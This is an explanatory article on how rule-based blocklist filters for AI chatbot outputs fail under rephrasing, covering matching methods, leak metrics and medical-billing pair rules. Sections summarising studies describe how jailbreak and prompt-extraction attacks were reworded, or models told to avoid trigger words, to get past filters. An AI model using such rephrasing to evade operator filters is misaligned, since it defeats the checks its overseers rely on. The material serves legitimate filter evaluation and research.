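# Robustness of rule-based blocklist filters for AI outputs under rephrasing

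## What a blocklist filter is and what counts as a leak

A blocklist filter is a program that blocks any output that matches an entry on a fixed list or a fixed rule. An entry can be a word, a phrase, a pattern of characters, or a pair of items that must not appear together. The technique is older than modern AI. Email services used word lists to catch spam, and health insurers use lists of forbidden pairs to catch bills that charge twice for the same work. Companies now also use these filters on the output of large language models, the programs that write chatbots' replies. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, lists what must not appear, and the filter checks each reply against that list before the customer reads it.

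Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant must never promise a refund, so the shop puts the word "refund" on its blocklist. If the assistant tells a customer, "You will get your money back," nothing on the list matches and the customer receives the promise. To measure how often this happens, we need to know where the filter sits, how it compares text, and what counts as a leak.

### Where a filter can sit

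Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AI models to other businesses, can filter both a customer's request and the model's response. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service first checks the request against all the filters the operator has configured, in parallel to save time. If a filter flags the request, the customer gets a prepared message and the service discards whatever the model produced. Otherwise, the service checks the response too. If a filter flags the response, the service replaces it with a prepared message or masks the sensitive parts; if not, the response reaches the application unchanged. The operator pays for a blocked response because the model has already written it.

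Many assistants are now agents that also call other programs, such as an order database or a payment system, which adds places to check. Microsoft lists four for its own platform: the user's input, the call that the agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. It estimates that each point where checks run adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. The choice of point matters for the refund rule because an assistant with access to a payment tool could issue a refund without mentioning it, and a filter on the final output would then have nothing to match.

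Filters on requests and filters on replies serve different purposes. A customer who asks "Can I have a refund?" breaks no rule, and a shop that blocked the question would turn away customers its assistant is there to help. Only the assistant's reply can contain the promise of a refund. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* describes controls in its agent-building product that let the operator apply a blocklist to user input, the agent's response, or both. The operator can choose whether a match leads to a fixed reply, a handover to another agent, or a newly generated answer. Microsoft's service cuts off the model's reply at the point where a match occurs.

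### How matching works

Exact matching looks for the entry as the operator typed it. Bedrock's word filters work this way. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* gives a limit of 10,000 entries of up to three words each, so the shop could not list "we will refund you" but could list "will refund you". Microsoft also allows 10,000 terms per list, each up to 1,000 characters long.

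Substring matching looks for the entry's characters anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API*, a reference for a chatbot-building tool, gives the example of "foo" matching "afoobar". In the same way, "refund" matches "refunding", as the shop wants, but also "nonrefundable", which the shop does not want to match.

Whole-word matching avoids flagging longer words that merely contain a blocked entry, but it also misses other forms of the entry. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines a whole-word match as one where word delimiters, such as spaces, surround the entry. A filter that blocks "refund" this way lets through both "nonrefundable" and "refunding".

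A regular expression is a pattern that matches a set of strings. For example, `\b(will refund|are refunding)\b` matches either "will refund" or "are refunding". The vertical bar means "or", and each `\b` marks the edge of a word. Google and Microsoft both accept regular expressions in their blocklists.

Here is how five possible replies fare under the four methods.

| Reply | Policy | Exact, "will refund you" | Substring, "refund" | Whole word, "refund" | The regular expression above |
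|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We will refund you today. | Forbids | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| We are refunding you today. | Forbids | Passes | Stops | Passes | Stops |
| You will get your money back. | Forbids | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| This ticket is nonrefundable. | Permits | Passes | Stops | Passes | Passes |
| I cannot promise a refund. | Permits | Passes | Stops | Stops | Passes |

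The regular expression does best here, but only because its author wrote it with these five sentences in view. It would miss "We will gladly refund you". No method catches "money back", because no entry contains the word "money". Operators can make matching a little less strict through normalisation, which first converts text to a standard form. Google's filter, for example, has a setting that ignores accents.

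### What a blocklist is not

A learned classifier is a program that learns its rule from labelled examples. The one in IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* splits a text into sentences and scores how likely each is to be harmful, based on its words, their relationships and their context. The operator of such a system sets a threshold instead of writing a list. Amazon's version for custom subjects takes a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, five sample phrases. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* warns against using it to catch individual words and directs operators to the word filter for that.

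Some operators go further and have a second language model check the conversation. Google's version reads the last ten messages by default, so it may recognise "you will get your money back" as a promise when the earlier messages concern a faulty kettle. A blocklist would miss the phrase unless someone had listed it. But nobody can look up in advance what a classifier will block, and its behaviour can change. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters and advises customers to keep testing them.

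Training a model to refuse makes it less likely to write the forbidden text, whereas a filter inspects text the model has already written. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* draws this distinction for Claude, the company's model. Claude has some resistance of its own to misuse, and developers can add screening around it. Written instructions are like training in that they work only to the extent that the model follows them. An advertiser who uses Google's AI to write ads can have both kinds of control. Google's *TextGuidelines* accepts up to 25 exact words or phrases to exclude, and up to 40 restrictions in ordinary language that guide the model as it writes.

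An allowlist reverses the default of a blocklist by stopping anything that isn't listed. OpenAI's guardrails library offers both for web addresses, so an operator can either ban certain domains or permit only certain domains. Anthropic similarly suggests restricting users to a limited set of prompts. An assistant that could send only pre-approved replies could promise a refund only if someone had approved a reply that did so. But it would be of little use to a customer with an unusual problem, which is why operators of general-purpose chatbots rarely rely on an allowlist for free text.

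### Why operators still use lists

Cost is one reason to use a blocklist filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for Europe lists word filters and regular-expression filters as free, while content filters and denied topics at the basic tier each cost about €0.26 per 1,000 units of text. Using a model to judge replies also takes time, and Google warns that its check delays the agent's answer.

Lists are also predictable. The same text and list always give the same verdict, which the operator can work out by hand. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a program can enforce a policy without error if the policy is only a set of banned phrasings that is regular in the mathematical sense. A company that wants to keep a competitor's name out of its chatbot's replies has a policy close to this.

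When a blocklist stops something, the operator can find out why. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* describes a record that includes the matched word, and Microsoft's service returns the name of the list. A classifier's score is much less useful for answering a complaint. Blocklists are also quick to change. A new term on a Microsoft blocklist takes effect in about five minutes without any retraining, so a shop that discovers it needs to block "money back" can do so the same morning.

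AI developers recommend blocklists for their own models. Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak*, for example, suggests running keyword filters and regular expressions over the model's outputs, but warns that no method is foolproof. It uses "leak" to mean an assistant disclosing confidential instructions, which differs from the sense defined below.

### The policy and the list

The policy is what the operator intends to forbid, as distinct from what the list names. Amer and colleagues treat a policy as the set of texts that a model could produce but must not. The shop's policy contains every reply that promises a refund, in any wording, but its list contains only one word.

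A leak is an output that violates the policy but passes the filter. Leaks can occur even when the filter works correctly. For example, "You will get your money back" passes because it matches nothing on the list. The reply is a near-equivalent form of a listed item, a different wording that the policy treats the same way. The opposite error is overblocking, where the filter stops outputs that the policy permits, such as "I cannot promise a refund."

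Counting leaks therefore requires someone to apply the policy, which can be hard. It may be unclear, for example, whether "The money should be with you by Friday" or "I have asked my manager to approve a refund" is a promise. Amer and colleagues point out that a policy becomes a definite set only once somebody specifies it. Two auditors who read the same 10,000 replies with different ideas of a promise will report different numbers of leaks for the same filter.

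### Three measures

Once an auditor has sorted the outputs into violating and permitted ones, three fractions describe the filter's performance:

- Leak rate = violating outputs that pass ÷ all violating outputs
- Leaked share = violating outputs that pass ÷ all outputs that pass
- Overblocking = permitted outputs that the filter stops ÷ all permitted outputs

Statisticians call these the false-negative rate, the false-omission rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 10,000 replies, of which 200 violate the policy, and the filter stops 150 of those 200 along with 100 permitted replies.

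| | Filter stops | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating replies | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Permitted replies | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

The leak rate is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. The leaked share is 50 ÷ 9,750, or about 0.5%. Overblocking is 100 ÷ 9,800, or about 1%. This can still be a nuisance, since 40% of the replies the filter stopped (100 of 250) were harmless.

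The same filter, tested on the same replies, can be reported as "25% leaked" or "0.5% leaked", depending on the denominator. The 25% is the leak rate, which is the number of leaked replies divided by the number the filter should have stopped. The 0.5% is the leaked share, which divides the same number by all the replies the filter let through. A reader who saw these figures in separate audits might wrongly conclude that the second filter was fifty times better.

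Comparing one leaked share with another is not safe either, because the figure depends heavily on how common violations were to begin with. Write *b* for the share of all outputs that violate the policy, *L* for the leak rate and *o* for overblocking. Then

leaked share = *bL* ÷ [*bL* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *o*)].

In the example, *b* is 2%. If it rises to 20%, 2,000 of 10,000 replies violate the policy. With the filter performing as before, 500 violating replies pass along with about 7,918 permitted ones, so the leaked share is about 5.9%, more than eleven times as high. If an assistant violates the policy in only 50 of 10,000 replies and its filter blocks nothing, the leaked share is 0.5%, about the same as in the original example, even though the leak rate is 100%.

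The leak rate depends on where the violating outputs came from, though it does not depend on *b* in this way. A list containing only the word "refund" will catch nearly every promise of a refund if the assistant nearly always uses that word, but it may catch almost nothing if testers coax the assistant into other phrasings. A leak rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated source of outputs. Amer and colleagues make a similar recommendation for rules about AI systems. They say that when a policy depends on meaning, its writer should state a tolerated error rate, as well as the pattern of use and the adversary to which that rate applies.

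Auditors can sometimes report only the leaked share, which requires just a sample of the outputs that passed. The leak rate also requires the number of violating outputs the filter stopped, and the operator may not have kept those outputs or may not release them.

### Why medical billing belongs here

Some of the audits in later sections come from medical billing, so they count money instead of replies. When a doctor or hospital treats a patient, it sends the payer, often an insurer, a claim, which is essentially a set of standard procedure codes that each name one medical service. The payer's software checks the claim against a list of forbidden pairs of codes. For example, if the price of an operation already covers closing the wound, a pair rule can stop a second payment when both codes appear together. Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, keeps a large table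 of such pairs. As in the refund case, there is a policy (do not pay twice for the same work) and a list, and a claim can violate the policy through a pair that nobody listed. The leaked share here is the part of the money paid that the policy forbade. Auditors have examined these rules for decades, far longer than anyone has examined chatbot filters. The rules also apply to claims that AI systems draft, since the software compares codes regardless of who or what chose them.

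## Different wordings of a listed item

Billing software can match a procedure code exactly because the code has one correct spelling. But a shop's AI assistant could word a promise of a refund in thousands of ways, and a filter that lists some of them misses the rest. How much it misses depends on which differences between two texts don't matter under the policy, and on how many of those differences the filter can remove before it compares the texts.

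### Equivalence is relative to a policy

Two outputs are equivalent relative to a policy if every rule in the policy either forbids both or permits both. A near-equivalent form of a listed item is an output that does not match the item but is forbidden by the same rule.

This definition does not mention meaning. The refund rule forbids both "We will refund you" and "We will refund your brother", although they mean different things. A rule against slang would forbid "You'll get your dough back" but allow "You'll get your money back", which means the same thing.

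Whether a filter should block a listed word can depend on how the word is used. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares derogatory uses of three slurs with reclaimed uses, in which people adopt a slur that others have aimed at them. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, flagged reclaimed uses of two of the slurs at high rates and assigned much the same hazard categories to both kinds of use. Those flags would be correct on a site that bans the words outright but would be overblocking on a site that bans only abuse.

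Researchers usually test filters with paraphrases because they are easy to produce in bulk. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, count a filter as perfectly robust if it gives a response and all its meaning-preserving paraphrases the same label. This tests only consistency, so a filter that passes everything would count as perfectly robust with a leak rate of 100%.

### Four hard cases

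The refund rule forbids promises, so the first difficulty is a reply that only hints at a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the chatbot told him to submit his ticket for the reduced rate within 90 days on the airline's refund application form. It did not say that the airline would pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal wrote that the chatbot had "suggested" he could apply after booking, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him $650.88, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

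To avoid such a judgment, a shop needs a wider policy that forbids any reply leading a customer to expect a refund the shop does not give. A blocklist entry for "refund" would have stopped the chatbot's reply only because the word was in the name of the form, and an entry for "will refund" would have let the reply through.

A filter can also block a harmless quotation. "You told us the driver said 'we will refund you'" contains a forbidden phrase but promises nothing. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied posts that rebut hateful or false claims, often by repeating them. In 1,826 pairs of claim and rebuttal, the longest shared run of text averaged 3.44 words. Bedrock's word filter accepts entries of up to three words, so an entry taken from a claim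 could easily match its rebuttal. Language models did better, but GPT-4, the best model tested, still labelled 8.89% of the rebuttals of hate speech as hateful and 10.21% of the rebuttals of misinformation as misinformation. Quotation marks do not show that a phrase is harmless, since "My manager says, 'we will refund you today'" passes on a real promise.

The policy permits the denial "We never promise refunds", but a substring filter for "refund" or "promise refunds" blocks it. Learned classifiers can make the same mistake. Pinneri and Louizos give the example of a classifier that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which is below the 0.5 cut-off and so counts as unsafe.

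Of the four cases, translation is the easiest to judge under the policy but the hardest to match with the list. "Nous vous rembourserons" is French for "we will refund you", so the rule also forbids it, but no English entry matches it. Adding French entries would help here, but it would not stop the filter from wrongly blocking the quotation and the denial.

### Levels of variation, and the step for each

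Two wordings can differ in their characters, in their word forms, or in everything except their meaning to the customer. Different normalisation steps handle different levels of variation.

| Level | A reply that the shop forbids | Step that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | We will REFUND you. | Case and Unicode folding, look-alike tables, edit distance |
| Word forms | We are refunding you. | Stemming |
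| Synonyms | We will reimburse you. | Synonym lists, embeddings |
| Description without naming | The £40 will be back in your account on Friday. | Embeddings |
| Other languages | Nous vous rembourserons. | Translation, multilingual embeddings |
| Encodings | The same promise in Morse code | Decoding |

Computers can store the same visible text in more than one way. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), part of the international standard for encoding text, calls such pairs canonically equivalent and defines two forms, NFC and NFD, that remove the difference. Two stronger forms, NFKC and NFKD, also merge characters that look different but stand for the same thing, such as full-width and ordinary letters. The Consortium's advice to programmers suggests the stronger forms for loose matching,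 but the standard warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text because they can destroy meaning, as when they turn 10² into 102. A filter can avoid that damage by normalising a copy for matching and delivering the original.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes text made up only of the basic letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard, so misspellings and digits substituted for letters remain. Ignoring differences between upper and lower case takes a separate step. Normalization also keeps the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" distinct, although a reader cannot tell them apart.

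Look-alike tables address that last problem. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a procedure that decomposes a string's characters, deletes invisible ones, replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike and decomposes the result again. Two strings count as confusable if they produce the same "skeleton". The procedure is meant for identifiers such as web addresses, where one company might impersonate another, and the Consortium acknowledges that it can be overly inclusive. Some of its checks flag large numbers of legitimate strings in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. It also turns the digit 1 into the letter "l", so a filter has to convert its list entries in the same way before comparing. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo reports that the table has about 6,565 mappings. Because the table and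 NFKC normalization disagree on those 31 characters, a filter that uses both can get different results depending on which one runs first.

A filter can catch misspellings by using edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Refnud" is two edits from "refund", so a filter that tolerates two edits catches it. But "refused" is also two edits away, so the same filter would block "Your bank refused the card." The synonym "reimburse" is six edits away, and a filter that tolerated six would match every six-letter word. Because edit distance measures only spelling, it can detect near-verbatim copying of a known passage but not the use of synonyms.

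**Word forms.** A stemmer cuts endings off words, so "refunds", "refunded" and "refunding" all become "refund". Combining stemming with whole-word matching fixes two mistakes from the earlier comparison of methods. The filter now blocks "refunding", and it allows "nonrefundable" because the stemmer leaves the prefix in place. However, it now wrongly blocks "This ticket is not refundable", because "refundable" also becomes "refund". Stemming also removes tense, so "We refunded you in March", which may be a fact about the customer's account, matches the same entry as a promise of a refund. A simple stemmer also won't connect "paid" with "pay", because the change is in the middle of the word.

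An operator can list synonyms of a blocked term by hand, but a description such as "The £40 will be back in your account on Friday" contains none. To compare whole sentences, a filter can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Programs usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The filter can then block any reply whose similarity to a listed sentence exceeds a threshold, which may catch "You will get your money back" even if nobody listed it.

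Embeddings reflect topic much more strongly than negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94, and none of the nine models Cao lists rated the paraphrase closer. Results over a large set of sentence pairs were better, but still poor for a filter. When human raters judged two sentences to be nearly identical in meaning, the models rated the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases. When the raters found the pair only roughly similar, the models rated the negation closer slightly more than half the time.

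In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant funding left the two versions with a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. For the shop, a threshold loose enough to catch most rewordings of "We will refund you" will probably also stop "We will not refund you". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports the same insensitivity to antonyms and addresses it with further training on examples of negation and hedging. Hedging matters for hints because "We may be able to refund you" comes very close to a promise without making one. Researchers can choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on its error rate, but this doesn't change the embedding.

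**Other languages.** A filter can translate each reply into English before matching, or use embeddings trained on many languages. But translation rarely produces the listed phrase. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) built a tool for recording all the correct translations of a sentence and found that ordinary sentences have billions. A program that translates the French promise might return "We will reimburse you", which is correct but doesn't match a list containing only "refund".

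A filter must decode a reply written in Morse code before checking it against the blocklist, and it can decode only the schemes its builders anticipated. Any encoding that the recipient can reverse produces another near-equivalent form of a listed item, which is why researchers use invertible encodings to prove limits on filtering.

### Counting the wordings

Suppose a promise has four replaceable words, as in "We will **gladly refund** your **whole payment**", and each has six acceptable options, including the original. That gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 wordings without changing the word order. In general, *n* replaceable words with *k* options each give *kⁿ* wordings. A fifth replaceable word brings the total to 7,776, and a sixth brings it to 46,656, more than four times the 10,000 entries that Amazon and Microsoft allow.

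Still, the operator does not need an entry for every wording. A single entry, "refund", matches the 216 wordings that contain it, and six entries, one for each verb, would match all 1,296. But some of those verbs are ordinary words, so listing "return" would also block "You can return the kettle at any branch". The reply about £40 on Friday would still pass because it contains none of the six verbs.

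The leak rate still depends on how often the assistant uses each wording. If it picked among the 1,296 wordings at random, a list containing only "refund" would let through five out of six promises.

### Paraphrasing the requests

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured what happens when someone rewords attacks to avoid a filter's vocabulary. The study, from June 2026, uses a list of the ten main risks of language-model applications published by OWASP, a community project on software security. It covers five of those risks and tests simple dummy chatbots with different layers of defence:

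- The first chatbot has no defences.
- The second has only a filter of eight regular expressions, which returns a fixed refusal when a request matches.
- The third has only budget controls: a cap on response length, a single permitted model and a limit of five requests a second.
- The fourth combines the filter and the budget controls, requires a login to view the available tools, and removes credentials and personal data from text.

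A fifth target puts the fourth's defences in front of a real model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On a fixed set of 17 test attacks, the regular expressions eliminated all successful jailbreaks (requests that get a model to break its rules) and all disclosures of the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). They had no effect on the other three risks. Maiorano then assembled 60 attack templates and had Gemini write five paraphrases of each, 300 in all, telling it to keep the intent and avoid the original trigger words. The table gives the share that the regular expressions blocked.

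| Category | Original prompts blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System-prompt disclosure | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| The other three categories | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| All | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

Every prompt in this test was an attack, and paraphrasing raised the share that got past the filter from 90% to 98%. Most attacks therefore got through even without paraphrasing. The filter had stopped all six jailbreaks in the fixed set, but it missed 80% of those in the broader one. The drops in block rates by category, 15 and 25 percentage points, are based on few prompts, and two blocked prompts account for the whole 25-point drop. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept their intent.

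In an earlier version of the measurement, the third and fourth chatbots blocked 98–100% of the prompts because the test sent 360 requests in quick succession and the rate limit rejected nearly all of them, regardless of content. With a pause of 300 milliseconds between requests, the budget controls blocked nothing, and the fourth chatbot blocked the same 10% and 2% as the regular expressions alone. Maiorano also found an error in the program that counted refusals. It searched for "I'm sorry", which one of the dummy chatbots used even in ordinary replies.

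The real Gemini model, behind the same filter, appeared to block nothing that the filter had missed. Maiorano cautions that this does not show that the model's safety training is weak. The corrected program may simply have missed Gemini's refusals. It searches for "cannot help with that" or an error code, so if Gemini refused in other words, the program would have counted the attack as getting through.

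### From requests to outputs

Maiorano's test applied regular expressions to requests. An expression that misses a phrase in a request will also miss it in a reply. However, the test's rates do not apply to outputs, because Gemini was instructed to avoid the trigger words when writing the paraphrases, whereas an assistant that promises a refund by mistake will often just write "refund".

Researchers often count refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which gives a rough measure of how phrase lists perform on outputs that nobody has disguised. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such a list with human labels on replies to 450 test prompts. The list matched the human labels on 90.0% of replies, and a learned classifier matched them on 96.3%. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a set of regular expressions matched the human majority label on 80.0% of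 replies and labelled more replies as refusals than the humans did. The errors include both missed refusals and false alarms, so these figures don't measure leak rates, but they suggest that even natural wording causes a phrase list to misclassify one reply in ten or one in five.

Classifiers that assess meaning are also sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model paraphrase responses to prompts about toxic language, then scored the results with six guard models, which are classifiers that check a language model's text for safety. Of the responses that a guard model had confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard model, had at least one paraphrase that the same model scored as safe. Each of those paraphrases would be a leak if the policy forbade the original. There were probably few responses in this group, since some of the percentages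 are as round as 60.00% and 75.00%. A response also counted if just one of its several paraphrases was scored as safe, so a typical paraphrase is likely to get through less often than these percentages. Among responses confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% flipped.

Training the guard models to give paraphrases similar scores cut their average flip rate by 45% to 81%. But when the researchers rewrote responses in styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk, the larger version of IBM's Granite Guardian flipped on 26.85% of the confidently safe responses, up from 18.90% before training.

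### Separating words from intent

A person making a request can also influence the wording of the reply, which brings output filters closer to Maiorano's conditions. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested this as part of *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (February 2026). They divide a chatbot's defences into four checkpoints, according to whether each examines the request or the reply and whether it looks at literal wording or intent. They took 81 harmful requests from public test sets and rewrote them with 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint. This gave 3,312 test cases across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they stood in January 2026.

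They targeted literal checks on the reply by asking for the information in an abstract format and telling the model to avoid telltale words. They targeted checks on the reply's intent by reversing the question, for example by asking how to detect the harmful act.

A language model graded each reply from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). The weighted score is the average grade divided by 3, so a reply that reveals some of the information counts as partial compliance.

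| Checkpoint targeted | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Request, literal | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Request, intent | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Reply, literal | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Reply, intent | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Of the three techniques aimed at the request's literal wording, the two that changed characters or split the text into pieces scored below the direct request on all three models. Only indirect phrasing scored above it, at 15% to 34%. The chatbots are trained models that can read altered spelling and may treat it as suspicious, while a blocklist without normalisation would fail to match it, so these results are not evidence that literal filters are strong. The authors use the four checkpoints to organise the tests and do not claim that the companies' systems contain four separate parts.

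The high scores in the last two rows also make checks on replies look weaker than they are. The prompts in those rows used innocent framing similar to that in the prompts aimed at the request's intent, so they combine two kinds of evasion. For Gemini, adding the second kind raised the score only from 72% to 78%.

The overall success rate depends heavily on the scoring. It is 22.6% if only full compliance counts, while the weighted score is 52.7%. The weights treat three partial leaks as equal to one complete answer, a convention that may not match the harm done. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, graded the replies and matched human grading on 91 of 100. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju repeated a sample of the tests ten times each and called 91.9% of the results stable, but that includes results that moved by one grade, a third of the scale. Only 48.9% received the same grade every time.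 They did not run a separate output filter on the replies, so none of these percentages is an output filter's leak rate.

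## Rules about pairs and larger combinations

The lists discussed so far contain wordings that break the policy on their own, but some policies forbid only a combination. Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "You asked for a refund of £40. I have approved your request." The first sentence repeats what the customer said and the second could be about a change of address, but together they promise a refund. Listing "refund" or "approved" alone would block many harmless replies, so the shop might list the two words as a pair.

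Medical billing has many rules of this kind. The *Medicaid National Correct Coding Initiative Policy Manual* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), covers billing to Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It says a doctor may bill for placing a needle in a vein if that is all they do, but not if they do it to inject a tracer for a scan, because the price of the scan includes placing the needle. Other pairs can't be billed together because they make no sense, such as removing one patient's womb both through the vagina and through the abdomen. The Chinese messaging service WeChat applies rules of the same form to keywords.

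### What a combination rule does

Let *C(x)* be the set of items in an output *x*, such as the words in a reply or the procedure codes on a claim. The operator writes a list of sets *S₁*, *S₂*, …, *Sₘ*. The filter stops *x* if, for at least one of them,

*Sᵢ* ⊆ *C(x)*,

which means that *x* contains every component of *Sᵢ*. A set with two components is a pair rule, and a set with one is an ordinary blocklist entry.

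Adding content to an output can only enlarge *C(x)*, so it can trigger a combination rule but never untrigger one. This limits the policies these rules can express. "We will not refund you" contains every word of "We will refund you", so any combination of single words that blocks the promise also blocks the refusal. The operator could add an exception for replies that contain "not", but then extra content can untrigger the rule, and "We will refund you, so do not worry" passes. Medicare's pair rules also have exceptions. For many pairs, the payer sets the rule aside if one of the codes has a modifier.

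A set also doesn't record how many times an item appears. X-rays of one breast and of both breasts have different procedure codes, and CMS forbids doctors to bill the one-sided code twice for a two-sided examination. But *C(x)* is the same whether a claim lists the one-sided code once or twice, so no combination rule can distinguish the two claims. CMS catches repeats with a different kind of rule that caps the units of a service a provider can bill for one patient in a day.

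Pair rules can overblock even when both codes are correct. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, describes an example in its notice *Expedited Implementation of January 2026 NCCI PTP Edits for COVID Vaccine Administration*. Under pair rules that took effect in October 2025, Medicare wrongly denied claims when a patient had a COVID-19 vaccine and another vaccine on the same day. CMS brought forward its next set of rules to fix the problem.

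### How fast combinations outgrow a list

The General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office, audits US federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Medicare Billing* (1998) put the number of procedure codes that physicians used at about 7,000. The possible combinations are

- pairs: 7,000 × 6,999 ÷ 2 = 24,496,500
- triples: 7,000 × 6,999 × 6,998 ÷ 6 = 57,142,169,000

A reviewer judging one combination per second without stopping would need a little over nine months for the pairs and about 1,800 years for the triples.

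The actual tables are large but cover only pairs. CMS's *Medicare NCCI Procedure to Procedure (PTP) Edits* lists 2,633,389 records for practitioners and 1,864,729 for hospital outpatient departments in the files that took effect in July 2026. According to CMS's *Medicaid NCCI Edit Files*, the practitioner and hospital files each have "significantly more" than 1,048,576 rows, the most that Excel can export to one file.

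Medicare's practitioner file thus has roughly one record for every nine possible pairs of 7,000 codes. This compares only scale, because the codes have changed since 1998 and most pairs of services are proper. According to CMS's *Quarterly Update to the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI) Procedure-to-Procedure (PTP) Edits* (2026), the October 2026 version of the files includes active and deleted pairs going back to January 1996. Payers need the deleted pairs because a state may process a claim months after the treatment and must then apply the pairs that were in force on the day of treatment, according to CMS's *Medicaid National Correct Coding Initiative Technical Guidance Manual* (2026).

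A list of pairs catches some triples, since any triple that contains a listed pair triggers that pair's rule. But each pair belongs to only 6,998 triples. Even if all 2,633,389 records were live and no two shared a triple, they would cover at most 18.4 billion triples, leaving at least 38.7 billion that contain no listed pair. Most of those are presumably harmless, but nobody has checked them individually.

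A policy can be much shorter as a sentence than as a table. "Do not bill separately for closing the incision" covers every operation and every way of closing a wound. Before software that compares codes can apply that rule, someone has to turn it into groups of codes. A group of 100 operations and a group of 30 closure codes make 3,000 pairs.

### Pairs that nobody listed

A forbidden combination can escape simply because the table lacks it. CMS knowingly leaves out some pairs. Its *NCCI Medicaid Policy Manual* (2026) forbids separate bills for closing a surgical incision, with few exceptions, but pairs the closure codes only with operations that have "identified problems". It also forbids most separate bills for a doctor's visit on the day of major surgery, but has no pair rules for that policy. In both cases, the manual tells doctors to bill correctly even where no rule would stop them.

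Other gaps exist because nobody thought of the combination. GAO's *Medicare Claims* (1995) describes commercial software that checked childbirth claims for services already included in the price of the birth. One insurer noticed a growing number of childbirth claims that added physical therapy, such as whirlpool baths and massages. The software had no check for that combination, so the insurer added one.

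The same report tested about 40,000 pairs that the agency then running Medicare was preparing to add to its table. GAO used the claims of 50 patients, in which one commercial firm's software had found 57 unbundled codes, meaning codes billed separately for work that a more comprehensive code covers. The proposed pairs would have caught 13 of the 57 and let through the other 44, or 77%. The sample is small, and the commercial systems in GAO's test did not match Medicare's rules exactly, so Medicare may have permitted some of the 44. The comparison also leaves out any unbundled codes that the firm's software missed.

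### An equivalent in place of a listed item

The shop's rule blocks outputs that contain both "approved" and "refund", such as "I have approved your refund". It misses "I have signed off your refund" and "I have approved your request for your money back", because rewording any one component is enough to avoid a match. Combination rules therefore miss more near-equivalent forms than single entries do.

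Suppose the list matches a share *q* of the wordings that the assistant uses for each component, and the assistant chooses the wordings independently. A rule with *k* components then catches *qᵏ* of the violations, and its leak rate is 1 − *qᵏ*. If *q* is 80%, the leak rate is 36% for two components, about 49% for three and about 59% for four.

| Components in the rule | Violations caught | Leak rate |
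|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |

The assistant's choices may not be independent in practice. For example, if it tends to use formal words together, a pair rule would catch more than 64%. Still, adding a component never makes a rule catch more. Operators add components to reduce overblocking, but doing so increases leaks.

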